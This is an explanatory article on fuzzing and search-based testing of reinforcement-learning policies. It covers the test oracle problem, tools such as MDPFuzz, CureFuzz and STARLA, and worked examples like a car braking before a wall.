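# Fuzz Testing and the Test Oracle Problem for Sequential Decision-Making Agents

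## What is a failing run, and what must a test oracle decide?

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, is a form of automated software testing in which a tool runs a program on a large number of generated inputs and records those that make it misbehave. The method comes from computer security, where the misbehaviour is usually a crash. In the early 2020s researchers began to apply it to agents that make a sequence of decisions, such as software that steers a simulated car or keeps a two-legged robot upright. When the simulated car hits something, the driving software may have made a mistake, or the test may have started the car in a position from which no driver could have saved it. This ambiguity seldom arises when fuzzing a program such as a file viewer. It makes it hard to build a test oracle for decision-making agents, meaning a procedure that decides whether an observed run counts as a bug in the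 system tested.

### Policies, states and runs

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that say how likely each next state is after the agent acts, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. Many definitions add a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, if two cars on the same road have the same position and speed and take the same action, each next state is equally likely for both, even if they arrived by different routes.

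A policy is the rule that picks the agent's next action from what it observes. In this literature, it is nearly always a neural network. The network takes in the observation as a list of numbers and outputs a probability for each possible action, and the agent takes the most probable one (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023, *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*). Nobody writes the decision rules by hand, so a tester cannot find them in the source code.

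Most of these policies come from reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts repeatedly in a simulator and the training procedure adjusts the network to collect more reward. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which presents a testing tool of that name, uses the example of a spaceship learning to land. The agent observes its position, its angle, how fast it is turning and whether its legs touch the ground. It can fire the main engine or either side thruster, or do nothing, and it earns reward for landing in the target area. If the reward gives too much weight to landing quickly, the trained policy may hit the surface at high speed. Because a policy can earn high reward and still be unsafe, testers usually define the bad condition separately, though some tools treat a total reward below a threshold as failure.

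Running a policy once produces a trajectory, an alternating sequence of states and actions from the starting state to the end of the run. A run fails if it meets the stated bad condition, regardless of who or what caused it.

### Fuzzing an ordinary program

Barton Miller and colleagues introduced the word "fuzz" in 1990 for a program that feeds a stream of random characters to another program. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) shows why purely random input leaves much of a program untested. Suppose a program does something interesting only if a 32-bit number equals 42. A random guess hits that value about once in four billion (2³²) tries. The odds are far worse for a structured file, because a program such as a music player will reject almost any random string of bytes before its deeper code runs.

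Most fuzzers therefore start from seeds, which are well-formed inputs such as a real music file, and mutate them by flipping bits, adding a small integer to a few bytes, or deleting and shuffling blocks. The result is still mostly valid but contains something the programmer may not have expected. Many fuzzers also use coverage guidance, which means that they record which parts of the code each input reaches. Such a fuzzer picks a seed, mutates it and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input. If the program doesn't crash but runs code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds the input to its pool of seeds. It discards all other inputs and repeats the process.

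The usual oracle in this loop is a crash. The operating system reports that a fatal error has ended the program, so the fuzzer needs no description of what the program should do. This oracle misses some bugs. Manès and colleagues give the example of a memory error that overwrites a pointer with another valid address, after which the program finishes with a wrong result. Tools called sanitizers expose many of these silent errors by stopping the program when they detect one.

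### What changes when the program is a policy

The fuzzing loop carries over to policies fairly directly. *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (2021) adapts it to driving, replacing file mutation with the choice of traffic scene settings, and program crashes with collisions or traffic violations. The input is thus a starting state or an environment setting. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared fuzzers on three simulated tasks that illustrate what testers vary and what they count as failure.

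| Task | What the test input fixes | When a run fails |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar: an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley | 2 numbers, position and velocity; the fuzzers change only the position | The car has not passed the goal position within 200 steps |
| BipedalWalker: a two-legged robot crosses rough ground | 15 numbers, including the shape of the terrain | The robot falls within 300 steps |
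| CARLA: a car drives through a simulated city | 66 numbers, including route, weather and other vehicles; the fuzzers change 63 | The car collides, or has not arrived within 200 steps |

Kang and colleagues call all of these failures crashes, as most of the literature does, although a "crash" in MountainCar means only that the car took too long to reach the goal.

The output also changes, from a single result to a whole run. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, put this in a compact form. Their test case is a pair *x* = (*s*₀, key), where *s*₀ is the starting state and the key fixes every random event in the simulator. Running policy π on *x* gives one trajectory, exec(*x*, π). A failure criterion TC then maps the trajectory to 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure, so the oracle is

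O(*x*, π) = TC(exec(*x*, π)).

Without the key, the same policy could pass on one run and fail on another from the same start. Ordinary fuzzing has a milder version of this problem. *SoK* (2024), a study of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, lists the system clock, random number calls and shared files among the things that make a program's runs hard to reproduce.

Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) concluded in *MDPFuzz* that the oracle should look for concrete bad outcomes rather than inconsistencies in single decisions. Much of the earlier work on testing neural networks looked for such inconsistencies in image classifiers. A tester would change a picture slightly and report a bug if the network's answer changed. To test whether inconsistencies matter for a driving policy, Pang and colleagues took 1,000 runs of 100 frames each and forced the steering hard to the left or right in randomly chosen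 frames. Changing one frame per run caused no collisions, changing ten caused collisions in 2.3% of runs, and changing half of all frames caused them in only 11.5%. An oracle that flagged every odd steering command would mostly have reported harmless ones. Because the frames were chosen at random, the experiment doesn't show whether one badly timed command can cause a collision. Pang and colleagues also chose to mutate only the starting state, because editing a frame in the middle of a run can produce a sequence of events that could not happen.

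Code coverage, which guides much ordinary fuzzing, is of little use for testing neural networks. A neural network is a chain of matrix multiplications. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that the branches in the code depend mostly on the sizes of the matrices, which do not change between inputs, so very different inputs run the same lines. In the experiments in *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly picked inputs reached 100% code coverage of every network tested.

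One proposed replacement was neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. The same ten inputs in *DeepXplore* never brought it above 34%, which suggested that it could better distinguish good test sets from poor ones. But Odena and Goodfellow cite a later result in which 25 random images of handwritten digits activated nearly all the neurons of a classifier. The two figures come from different networks, and coverage also depends on how strongly a neuron must respond to count as active. A more serious problem is that coverage may be unrelated to what testers care about. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites preliminary experiments that found no significant correlation between such coverage measures and a network's performance or its robustness to attack. Fuzzers for policies can instead track the states a run passes through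 and keep an input if it leads to new states.

### The oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines a test oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one. Inputs are easy to generate, but each is useful only if someone or something can judge whether the program handled it correctly. Elaine Weyuker described the extreme case in a 1982 paper on what she called non-testable programs, which people write because they do not already know the correct output.

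In their survey, Barr and colleagues classify test oracles by where their information comes from. A specified oracle compares behaviour with a formal specification. A derived oracle relies on other evidence, such as an older version of the program, an independently written program for the same job, or a metamorphic relation. A metamorphic relation links the correct results on two inputs, and is useful when the correct result on either input alone is unknown. For example, a tester may not know what a program for *eˣ* should return for 0.3, but the results for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1. An implicit oracle uses knowledge that holds for almost any program, such as that it should not crash. Where none of these is available, a person has to judge the output.

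Fuzzing succeeded on ordinary software largely because the implicit oracle takes no work to write and holds for nearly every input. A file viewer should never crash on a garbled file, because it can always show an error message and stop. A policy cannot reject the situation it starts in. If the simulation begins with a car at full speed just short of a wall, the car will hit the wall whatever the policy does, so the collision is not evidence that the policy drives badly.

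In the survey's terms, an oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. In ordinary fuzzing, the crash oracle's main weakness is unsoundness, because it accepts programs that return a wrong result without crashing. For policies, incompleteness is the bigger problem, because the oracle rejects runs in which no policy could have done better. The oracle can also be unsound when the environment is partly random, because it may accept a run in which the policy took a needless risk but happened not to fail.

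Eniser, Gros and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022), compare someone testing a policy to Weyuker's tester. The policy's tester doesn't know what the best possible policy would have achieved from the same start. In general, finding that out means solving the task optimally, and testing is attractive because it avoids having to do so. Eniser and colleagues observe that earlier testing work had mostly skipped this question and assumed that a well-designed system could always avoid the failure. The assumption affects reported results because, as Kang and colleagues note, starts from which the task is impossible inflate the crash rate and make a policy look less robust than it is.

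### A car, a wall and two crashes

A small example shows what the oracle has to decide. A car starts *d* cells from a wall, moving at speed *v*. At each step it either holds its speed or brakes by 1, then moves forward by its new speed. It crashes if it reaches the wall. There is no randomness, and a car at speed 0 stays where it is.

If the car brakes at every step, it covers *v* − 1 cells, then *v* − 2, and so on down to 0, for a total of *v*(*v* − 1)/2. No other sequence of actions covers fewer cells, so a state is survivable exactly when this total is less than *d*. At speed 4 the total is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the car needs a gap of at least 7.

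The policy under test holds its speed until the gap is 5 or less, and then brakes. At speed 4, it always brakes too late. If a fuzzer tries the starting states (*d* = 12, *v* = 4) and (*d* = 6, *v* = 4), both runs will end in a crash.

| Start | Gap | Speed | Action | Cells moved | Survivable before the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 4) | 12 | 4 | hold | 4 | yes |
| | 8 | 4 | hold | 4 | yes |
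| | 4 | 4 | brake | 3 | no |
| | 1 | 3 | brake | crash | no |
| (6, 4) | 6 | 4 | hold | 4 | no |
| | 2 | 4 | brake | crash | no |

Both runs are failures, but only the crash from (12, 4) is an avoidable failure, meaning that some other policy would have succeeded from the same start. A car that braked from the beginning would have stopped with 6 cells to spare. From (6, 4), even full braking carries the car exactly to the wall.

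A bug state is a state from which the tested policy does worse than the best possible policy. The states (12, 4) and (8, 4) are bug states, since this policy crashes from them and a better one would not. The state (4, 4) is not a bug state, because every policy would crash from it. A faulty decision is a single action that takes the agent from a state where it can still rule out failure to one where it cannot. In the run from (12, 4), the faulty decision is to hold speed at a gap of 8. Holding speed at a gap of 12 was not faulty, since braking one step later would still have prevented the crash. The run from (6, 4) contains no faulty decision, even though the policy holds its speed where a sensible driver would brake, because the agent could no longer rule out failure when the run began.

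An oracle that treats every crash as a bug reports two bugs here, but only one is real. For the car, a start is survivable if *v*(*v* − 1)/2 < *d*. We have no such formula for realistic simulators. In CARLA, whether a start is survivable depends on how 66 numbers combine under constraints that nobody has written down, and Kang and colleagues judged it impractical to check every generated configuration.

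## How do coverage-guided fuzzers look for failing runs?

Most fuzzers for policies don't check whether a starting state is survivable, because nobody can list all the survivable starts of a realistic simulator. They search for starting states from which a run ends badly and report each one as a bug. Most reuse the loop of ordinary fuzzing and differ mainly in how they decide that a run is new.

### The MDPFuzz loop

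Pang and colleagues built MDPFuzz, the first black-box fuzzer for policies of this kind. It uses only the sequence of states and the total reward from each run, so it needs no access to the network's weights or the simulator's transition rules. Pang and colleagues tested it on five systems. Two were driving policies in CARLA, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating an expert driver. The others were the BipedalWalker robot, a neural-network version of the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, and Coop Navi, a game in which three agents must reach landmarks without hitting each other.

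A campaign begins with about two hours of random sampling, which fills the pool with starting states. For each one, MDPFuzz runs the policy from the start itself and from a slightly perturbed copy. It then computes the sensitivity of the start:

sensitivity(*s*₀) = |*r* − *r*′| / ‖Δ*s*‖

Here *r* and *r*′ are the total rewards of the two runs, and ‖Δ*s*‖ is the size of the perturbation. Suppose a start earns a reward of 50. If a perturbation of size 0.5 lowers the reward to 20, the sensitivity is 60. If the same perturbation lowers it only to 47, the sensitivity is 6. A high value means a small change in the start has a large effect on the run, which is common near the border between success and failure.

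The main loop then runs for 12 hours. MDPFuzz draws a start from the pool with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, so a start with sensitivity 60 comes up ten times as often as one with sensitivity 6. It mutates the start by adding a little random noise. In CARLA, the noise shifts the positions and angles of all 100 vehicles, and in BipedalWalker it changes the sequence of ground types ahead of the robot. MDPFuzz runs the policy from the mutated start and checks whether the run contains a crash. If it does, the start goes on the list of failures and the fuzzer does not mutate it further. If there is no crash, the start joins the pool when at least one of two conditions holds:

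- The total reward is lower than it was for the start that the fuzzer mutated.
- The sequence of states is unlike the sequences from earlier runs.

MDPFuzz discards every other start and draws again.

The reward condition lets the fuzzer approach a failure in stages. A driving policy loses reward for running a red light or breaking the speed limit, so a series of mutations that each lower the reward may end in a collision, even if none of the earlier runs crashed. This works only if the failure coincides with low reward, and Pang and colleagues require anyone who configures the tool with a new kind of crash to ensure that it does. The novelty condition lets the fuzzer keep adding to its pool even when it can no longer lower the reward around one weak spot.

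### How MDPFuzz decides that a run is new

Comparing each new run with every earlier one becomes slow as runs accumulate. In the CARLA setting, where a run consists of 100 states with 17 numbers each, Pang and colleagues needed 54 seconds to compare one run with 1,000 others and 157 seconds for 3,000. MDPFuzz instead estimates a probability density from the earlier runs and computes the density of the new run. A low density means that few earlier runs resembled the new one.

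A whole run in this setting is a point in 1,700 dimensions, which is far too many for a reliable density estimate. The Markov property offers a way around this. If the next state depends only on the current one, the density of a run of *M* states splits into steps:

p(*s*₀, …, *s*ₘ₋₁) = p(*s*₀) × ∏ p(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) / p(*s*ₜ), for *t* from 0 to *M* − 2

Each ratio is the density of the next state given the current state. MDPFuzz therefore needs only two density estimates, one for single states (17 numbers) and one for pairs of consecutive states (34 numbers). It makes each estimate with a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves, each with its own centre and spread. The density is high where many earlier points lie and low elsewhere. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, give the settings that the original team confirmed to them: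 ten curves in each mixture, and a threshold of 0.01 below which a run counts as new.

The table works through the formula for three invented runs of a car, with three states each.

| Run | p(*s*₀) | p(*s*₀, *s*₁) / p(*s*₀) | p(*s*₁, *s*₂) / p(*s*₁) | Density of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: common start, car keeps its lane | 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5 | 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6 | 0.06 |
| B: common start, car swerves | 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05 | 0.075 / 0.25 = 0.3 | 0.003 |
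| C: rare start, car keeps its lane | 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.01 = 3 | 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6 | 0.018 |

Only run B falls below 0.01, so only it counts as new. Its second state is as common as run A's, with a density of 0.25 in both. Run B is unusual because of its move from the first state to the second, which the mixture for single states could not have detected on its own.

After MDPFuzz finds a new run, it updates both mixtures so that similar runs no longer count as new. Standard expectation maximization would refit the mixtures to all recorded runs each time, so MDPFuzz uses an incremental version, DynEM, which keeps running statistics and updates the mixtures with a constant amount of computation. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a run with a density of 0.008 falls below the threshold and enters the pool. The update raises its density to 0.048, and MDPFuzz then keeps similar runs only if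 they lower the reward. In the CARLA setting, the novelty check took 0.25 seconds per run, regardless of how many runs came before.

The method has weaknesses that are not obvious from the formula. Run C contains a ratio of 3, which is possible because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the released code caps every ratio at 1, which lowers the density of run C from 0.018 to 0.006 and makes the run count as new. With the cap, the density cannot rise as a run gets longer. In a run of 100 states, 99 ratios of 0.95 multiply to about 0.006, so the run counts as new although no step in it was unusual. Without the cap, 99 ratios of 1.05 multiply to about 125. Small errors in the estimated ratios can therefore determine whether a long run passes a fixed threshold.

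Mazouni and Gotlieb also found that the code updates the single-state mixture with only the first state of each run, and the pair mixture with a tenth of the states. The original team defended this as a compromise between speed and accuracy, and added that the mixtures are not powerful enough to estimate long sequences. The Markov assumption is also doubtful in CARLA, because each recorded state has only 17 numbers, too few to give the positions of 100 vehicles. Two recorded states can therefore be identical while the traffic around the car differs.

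### Novelty as prediction error

He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, present CureFuzz, which replaces the density estimate with two small neural networks. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers use it to encourage an agent to explore. Both networks take in a state and output a list of numbers. The first, called the target network, has random weights that never change, so its outputs carry no meaning. CureFuzz trains the second, the predictor network, to reproduce the target's outputs on the states that come up during fuzzing. The novelty of a state is the squared difference between the two outputs:

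E(*s*) = ‖T(*s*) − P(*s*)‖²

Suppose the target network outputs (0.3, −0.8) for some state and the predictor outputs (0.1, −0.2). The error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. After training on many similar states, the predictor might output (0.28, −0.75), and the error drops to about 0.003. The error usually stays high in regions the fuzzer has not visited, because the predictor has not trained on examples from them. CureFuzz averages the error over all states in a run and keeps the start if the average exceeds a threshold. Like MDPFuzz, it also keeps a start if the reward has fallen.

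The two tools also choose starts from the pool differently. In MDPFuzz, novelty affects only whether a start enters the pool, after which sensitivity alone decides how often the fuzzer draws it. CureFuzz draws starts in proportion to a score with three parts:

score = exp(−*α* × reward) + exp(*β* × novelty) + *γ* × spread

The constants *α*, *β* and *γ* set the weight of each part. "Spread" is the distance between the final state of the original run and that of a run from a slightly perturbed start. He and colleagues call this quantity robustness, although a large value means the policy's behaviour is less stable. The score favours starts with low reward, unfamiliar states or unstable outcomes, and any one of these can give a start a high rank. The formula provides no natural way to compare them, so the tester's choice of constants determines how much a drop in reward counts relative to a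 new kind of run.

Prediction error doesn't require assuming bell-shaped clusters or multiplying a long series of ratios. But because CureFuzz averages the error over single states, it doesn't directly measure how unusual transitions are. If all the states of run B in the table above were familiar from other runs, the predictor would match the target well on each of them, and CureFuzz would miss the swerve unless the state itself recorded it, for example as a sideways speed.

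### Stopping a run early, or generating a fresh start

MDPFuzz and CureFuzz assess a run's novelty after it ends, while SeqDivFuzz, by Wang and colleagues, does so during the run. As Kang and colleagues describe it, SeqDivFuzz compares the states so far with stored reference runs, called golden sequences. It does this with a Siamese network, a neural network that processes two inputs with the same weights to measure how similar they are. A voting rule then determines whether the run continues. If the run is too similar to the stored ones, SeqDivFuzz stops it and uses the time to try another starting state.

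Stopping a run early is a risk because a run that hasn't ended has no verdict. In the car and wall example from the previous section, the tested policy holds its speed until the gap is 5 or less and then brakes. From a gap of 7 at speed 3, the car passes through gaps of 4 and 2 and stops with one cell to spare. From a gap of 6 at the same speed, it passes through gaps of 3 and 1 and then hits the wall. The two runs differ by only one cell at each step until the crash, so a similarity test that had stored the first run could easily stop the second before it failed. The crash was avoidable, since a car that braked from the beginning would have stopped in time.

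*Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) generates each test case from scratch instead of mutating earlier ones. Its generator is a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in many small steps. According to Kang and colleagues, the model first trains on normal runs to learn what ordinary test inputs look like. The tool then fine-tunes the model with a reward for test cases whose runs end in a state unlike earlier endings, which gradually shifts its output from ordinary situations towards ones with unusual outcomes.

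Because the generator does not start from a parent input, it can move to a distant part of the input space in one step, which a fuzzer that adds small noise cannot do. Li and colleagues also argue that a learned generator keeps test cases practical and valid. This is plausible for constraints that appear in the training data, such as cars being on roads. But a generated start may still be unsurvivable, because it can resemble ordinary traffic and leave no time to brake.

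He et al. object that a measure based only on the final state ignores the hundreds of steps before it. For example, two cars may hit the same spot on the same wall, one because it braked late and the other because it steered the wrong way. Their final states are so similar that the runs count as near duplicates, though a measure over the whole run can separate them. An advantage of the final-state measure is that it ignores earlier differences that didn't affect how the run ended.

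### What a test costs

The time for one test consists of the simulated run and the fuzzer's own analysis. In the first MDPFuzz evaluation, the fuzzer ran about 3,500 tests of the CARLA policy trained by reinforcement learning in 12 hours, or one every 12 seconds. In the same time, it ran about 531,000 tests for Coop Navi, which simulates far less physics, or one every 0.08 seconds. An extra quarter of a second of analysis would hardly matter in CARLA, but it would have quadrupled the time per test in Coop Navi.

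He et al. timed the analysis alone. MDPFuzz took between 0.03 and 0.99 seconds per test, depending on the system, while CureFuzz took 0.011 seconds or less on all five systems. They left the diffusion-based generator out of this comparison because it retrains its model in every iteration.

Kang and colleagues later gave each tool 12 hours on each of three tasks and counted the tests it completed. Dividing the 12 hours by each count gives the average time per test, including the simulated run. Their random baseline does almost no analysis, so its time per test is roughly the time the simulation takes by itself.

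| Tool | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.07 s | 0.10 s | 18.2 s |
| MDPFuzz (updated version) | 0.10 s | 0.12 s | 22.6 s |
| CureFuzz | 0.50 s | 0.49 s | 19.5 s |
| Diffusion-based generator | 0.17 s | 0.43 s | 18.2 s |
| SeqDivFuzz | 0.50 s | 5.8 s | 20.9 s |

These figures reverse the order that He and colleagues reported for MDPFuzz and CureFuzz on BipedalWalker. The two teams used different hardware and different versions of MDPFuzz, so a method's running time depends heavily on who implements it. Kang and colleagues attribute CureFuzz's slowness to training its predictor network.

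SeqDivFuzz is the most surprising case, because its purpose is to save time. A complete BipedalWalker run takes about 0.1 seconds, so stopping one early cannot save more than that. The average test with SeqDivFuzz took 5.8 seconds. Early stopping can save time overall only where simulation is slow. Even in CARLA, a test with SeqDivFuzz took longer on average than a random one.

### The first results

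The designers of these tools measured success by the number of crashes found in 12 hours. The first column of results in the table below comes from Pang and colleagues, who averaged results over three campaigns per system. The other columns come from He and colleagues, who averaged over five and reran the two older tools for comparison.

| System | MDPFuzz, first evaluation | MDPFuzz, rerun | Diffusion-based generator | CureFuzz |
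|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 162 | 120 | 158 | 295 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 88 | 86 | 113 | 181 |
| ACAS Xu | 136 | 183 | 138 | 268 |
| Coop Navi | 81 | 52 | 185 | 85 |
| BipedalWalker | 124 | 126 | 281 | 658 |

CureFuzz found the most crashes on every system except Coop Navi, where the diffusion-based generator found more than twice as many. However, He and colleagues plotted those crashes and saw that they clustered near the edges of the permitted area.

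Both teams also tested their fuzzer without its novelty measure. After the first four hours on ACAS Xu, MDPFuzz without the density estimate found hardly any new crashes and soon ran out of starts to mutate, while the full version found 37 more in the remaining eight hours. On the CARLA policy trained by reinforcement learning, CureFuzz averaged 46 crashes without prediction error and 295 with it. Neither team compared its fuzzer with purely random testing, and Mazouni and Gotlieb later found, contrary to these results, that MDPFuzz usually does better without its density estimate.

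### A bad ending counts as a bug

All the crash counts above rest on the same kind of oracle. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz use a single check on the states of a run to decide whether to list its start as a bug. Mazouni and Gotlieb describe the general procedure similarly, with the oracle checking the final state of each test. The bad condition is a collision in CARLA, ACAS Xu and Coop Navi, and a fall in BipedalWalker. He et al. add that low reward without such an event is not a failure, and they applied the same conditions when they reran the diffusion-based generator. Kang et al., who also ran SeqDivFuzz, counted a late arrival in CARLA as a crash too. None of the four search procedures checks whether a different policy would have avoided the bad outcome.

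Betten and colleagues point out that testers need extra analysis to confirm that their test cases are solvable. Pang and colleagues tried to ensure solvability in advance by restricting the inputs. In CARLA, the tested car begins at rest, and they state that the simulator prevents the other vehicles from causing a crash, so the car could always avoid a collision by staying where it is. In BipedalWalker, the ground starts flat and has a flat piece between any two hurdles. In ACAS Xu, they cap the speed of all aircraft at 1,100 feet per second. They conclude from these restrictions that every crash they found was avoidable.

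The argument is strongest for CARLA, where the car can avoid a collision from every start by staying where it is, provided the other vehicles behave as promised. For BipedalWalker and ACAS Xu, the restrictions make hopeless starts less likely, but Pang and colleagues do not show a successful run from each start they report. Even the CARLA argument depends on what counts as failure. A car that stays where it is never arrives, so it would fail under the time limit that Kang and colleagues use.

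If the inputs are not restricted in this way, reward guidance can lead the fuzzer to starts from which no policy can avoid failure. In the car and wall example, suppose the tested policy is the best possible one, which brakes at every step, and the reward is the number of cells left when the car stops. At speed 4 the car needs 6 cells to stop, so the reward is 6 from a gap of 12, 3 from a gap of 9, and 1 from a gap of 7. Because a smaller gap lowers the reward, the fuzzer keeps each new start and mutates it again. At a gap of 6 the car hits the wall, and the fuzzer wrongly reports a bug in the policy.

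## How do search-based methods look for failing runs?

Search-based testing treats finding failures as an optimisation problem. The tester chooses a measure of how promising a test is, such as how close it came to failure, and an optimisation algorithm looks for tests that improve it. This overlaps with fuzzing, since MDPFuzz also prefers starting situations that lower the reward. But the fuzzers in the previous section change only the starting situation, while some search-based methods search over whole runs or the random events within them.

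### A genetic algorithm over whole runs

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats this over many generations. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to runs of a policy. Its tool, STARLA, treats each run as a candidate solution whose genes are the run's state-action pairs. The first population comes from running the policy from random starts.

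STARLA scores each run in three ways and looks for low values of each:

- **Reward:** the total reward of the run.
- **Predicted safety:** one minus the estimated probability that the run contains a failure. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, makes the estimate from the kinds of state that occur in the run.
- **Certainty:** the average gap between the probability of the action the policy chose and that of its second choice. If the gap is small, a slight change in the state may change the action.

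The second score is useful when a run earns high reward but comes close to failure.

STARLA combines two runs by cutting both where they pass through similar states and swapping the endings. It compares states using the policy's Q-values, which estimate the total reward to expect after each possible action. Two states count as similar if, for every action, their Q-values divided by a constant *d* round up to the same integer. With *d* = 1, a state with Q-values of 4.2 and 3.6 matches one with 4.9 and 3.1, because both round up to 5 and 4. If the second run failed soon after the cut, one of the new sequences joins the beginning of the first run to that failure.

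A match does not guarantee that the combined run could happen. A state with Q-values of 4.2 and 4.6 also matches one with 4.6 and 4.2, although the policy ranks a different action highest in each. During the search, STARLA doesn't check whether a combined run could happen, because simulation takes a lot of computation. It simulates only mutated runs, in which it slightly changes one state and lets the policy continue from there.

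At the end, STARLA replays the best runs and keeps those that fail. If the policy chooses a different action from the recorded one, STARLA shows it the recorded state in place of the current one, and discards the run if the policy still deviates. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this substitution by comparing it to sensor noise, and found that most of the substituted states were close to the real ones. But some of these failures may occur only if the policy receives a false observation at the right moment. Such failures are weaker evidence against the policy than those that follow from the starting state alone.

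Zolfagharian and colleagues tested STARLA on Cart-Pole, where a moving cart must balance a pole, and on a version of MountainCar. A run failed if the cart left its track or the car crossed the left edge of the valley. With about 6,900 simulated runs in Cart-Pole, STARLA found 2,861 failures on average and random testing found 2,291. With about 4,400 runs in MountainCar, STARLA found 657 and random testing found 591. Because the policies failed in 33% and 13% of runs under random testing, the comparison is weak evidence about well-trained policies, which fail much less often.

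### One test for each kind of behaviour

A list of 2,861 failures may contain the same mistake hundreds of times. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues argue that testers should look for varied failures rather than as many as possible. They use quality-diversity optimisation, a family of evolutionary algorithms common in robotics, where a researcher may want to find many different ways for a robot to leave a maze.

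The tester first picks measurements that describe how the policy behaved. For the spacecraft landing task, Mazouni and colleagues used the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. The MAP-Elites algorithm divides the possible combinations of these values into a grid, here 50 by 50, and keeps an archive with at most one test per cell. It repeatedly picks a stored test, mutates it and runs the policy on the mutated test. It stores the new test if the run falls in an empty cell, and otherwise keeps whichever of the two tests has the lower reward.

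Suppose the archive contains a test that ends in a hard landing on the left with a reward of −120. A new test with a similar landing and a reward of −180 replaces it. A test that ends in a gentle landing on the right with a reward of −50 goes in another cell, so it isn't compared with either. After the search, the tester picks out the stored tests that failed.

Mazouni and colleagues also tried Novelty Search, which does not use reward and searches only for unusual behaviour. MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing on all three of their tasks, while Novelty Search's results were less stable.

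How varied the failures are depends on the chosen measurements. Compared with random testing, both algorithms in the landing task found failures with more varied first landings but more similar final states. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many different places and then hit the same edge of the terrain. A grid based on the first landing counts these as different failures, even if they have the same cause.

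### The most likely way to fail

Unlike these scores, adaptive stress testing takes into account how likely a failure is in practice. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that a tester with enough control over the surroundings can almost always cause a failure, for example by making an oncoming car swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment. They therefore look for the most probable failing run.

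The search chooses a disturbance *x*ₜ at each step, such as a gust of wind, an error in a sensor reading or a move by another driver. It needs a model of how probable each disturbance is, which the tester builds from data or expert knowledge. The goal is to

maximise ∏ p(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), provided that the run ends in failure.

Lee and colleagues turn this into a reinforcement learning problem in which a second agent chooses disturbances to make the system under test fail. At each step before the run ends, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. At the end, it receives a fixed bonus if the system failed, or otherwise a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from failing. If the gap between bonus and penalty is large enough, the agent first learns to cause a failure and then to make it as probable as possible.

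Suppose two sequences of three disturbances both end in a collision. The first consists of fairly ordinary events with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.1. The second has two very common events and a rare swerve, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, which multiply to about 0.0008. The natural logarithms of the probabilities add up to −2.3 for the first sequence and −7.1 for the second, so the agent scores higher with the first.

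Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The software kept an internal state that the tester could not read or set, so the search could not jump straight back to an interesting moment. Instead, they had the search choose a random seed at each step, which fixes the disturbance. To return to an earlier moment, the search restarts the simulator and replays the same seeds. Monte Carlo tree search organises these choices into a tree. It follows branches that have earned high reward or that it has seldom tried, adds a new seed, finishes the run with random seeds and updates its reward estimates. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) lists deep reinforcement learning among the other algorithms that researchers have used for the search.

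A likely failure matters for a risk assessment even if the system could not have prevented it, but it doesn't show that the system made a mistake. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022) object in *Debugging a Policy* that such testing makes sense only if failures are avoidable by design. Lee and colleagues partly address the problem with a second version of their method, which looks for disturbances under which the tested system fails but a baseline system does not.

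### Estimating how often rare failures occur

A tester may also want to know how often a policy fails. The standard approach is to run the policy from randomly drawn situations and count the failures, but if failures are rare, even a large sample may contain none. Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, direct most runs to situations where failure seems likely. A policy that hardly ever fails provides few examples of these situations, so they learn to recognize them from related but less robust agents, and can reuse data from the tested agent's own training.

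Sampling risky situations more often inflates the measured failure rate, but the tester can correct for this by weighting the results. Suppose 1% of situations are risky, and the policy fails in one in 1,000 of those and never elsewhere. The true failure rate is then one in 100,000. If the tester draws half of all runs from the risky group, about one run in 2,000 fails. Risky situations are overrepresented by a factor of 50, so each failure counts as 1/50, and the estimate is again one in 100,000.

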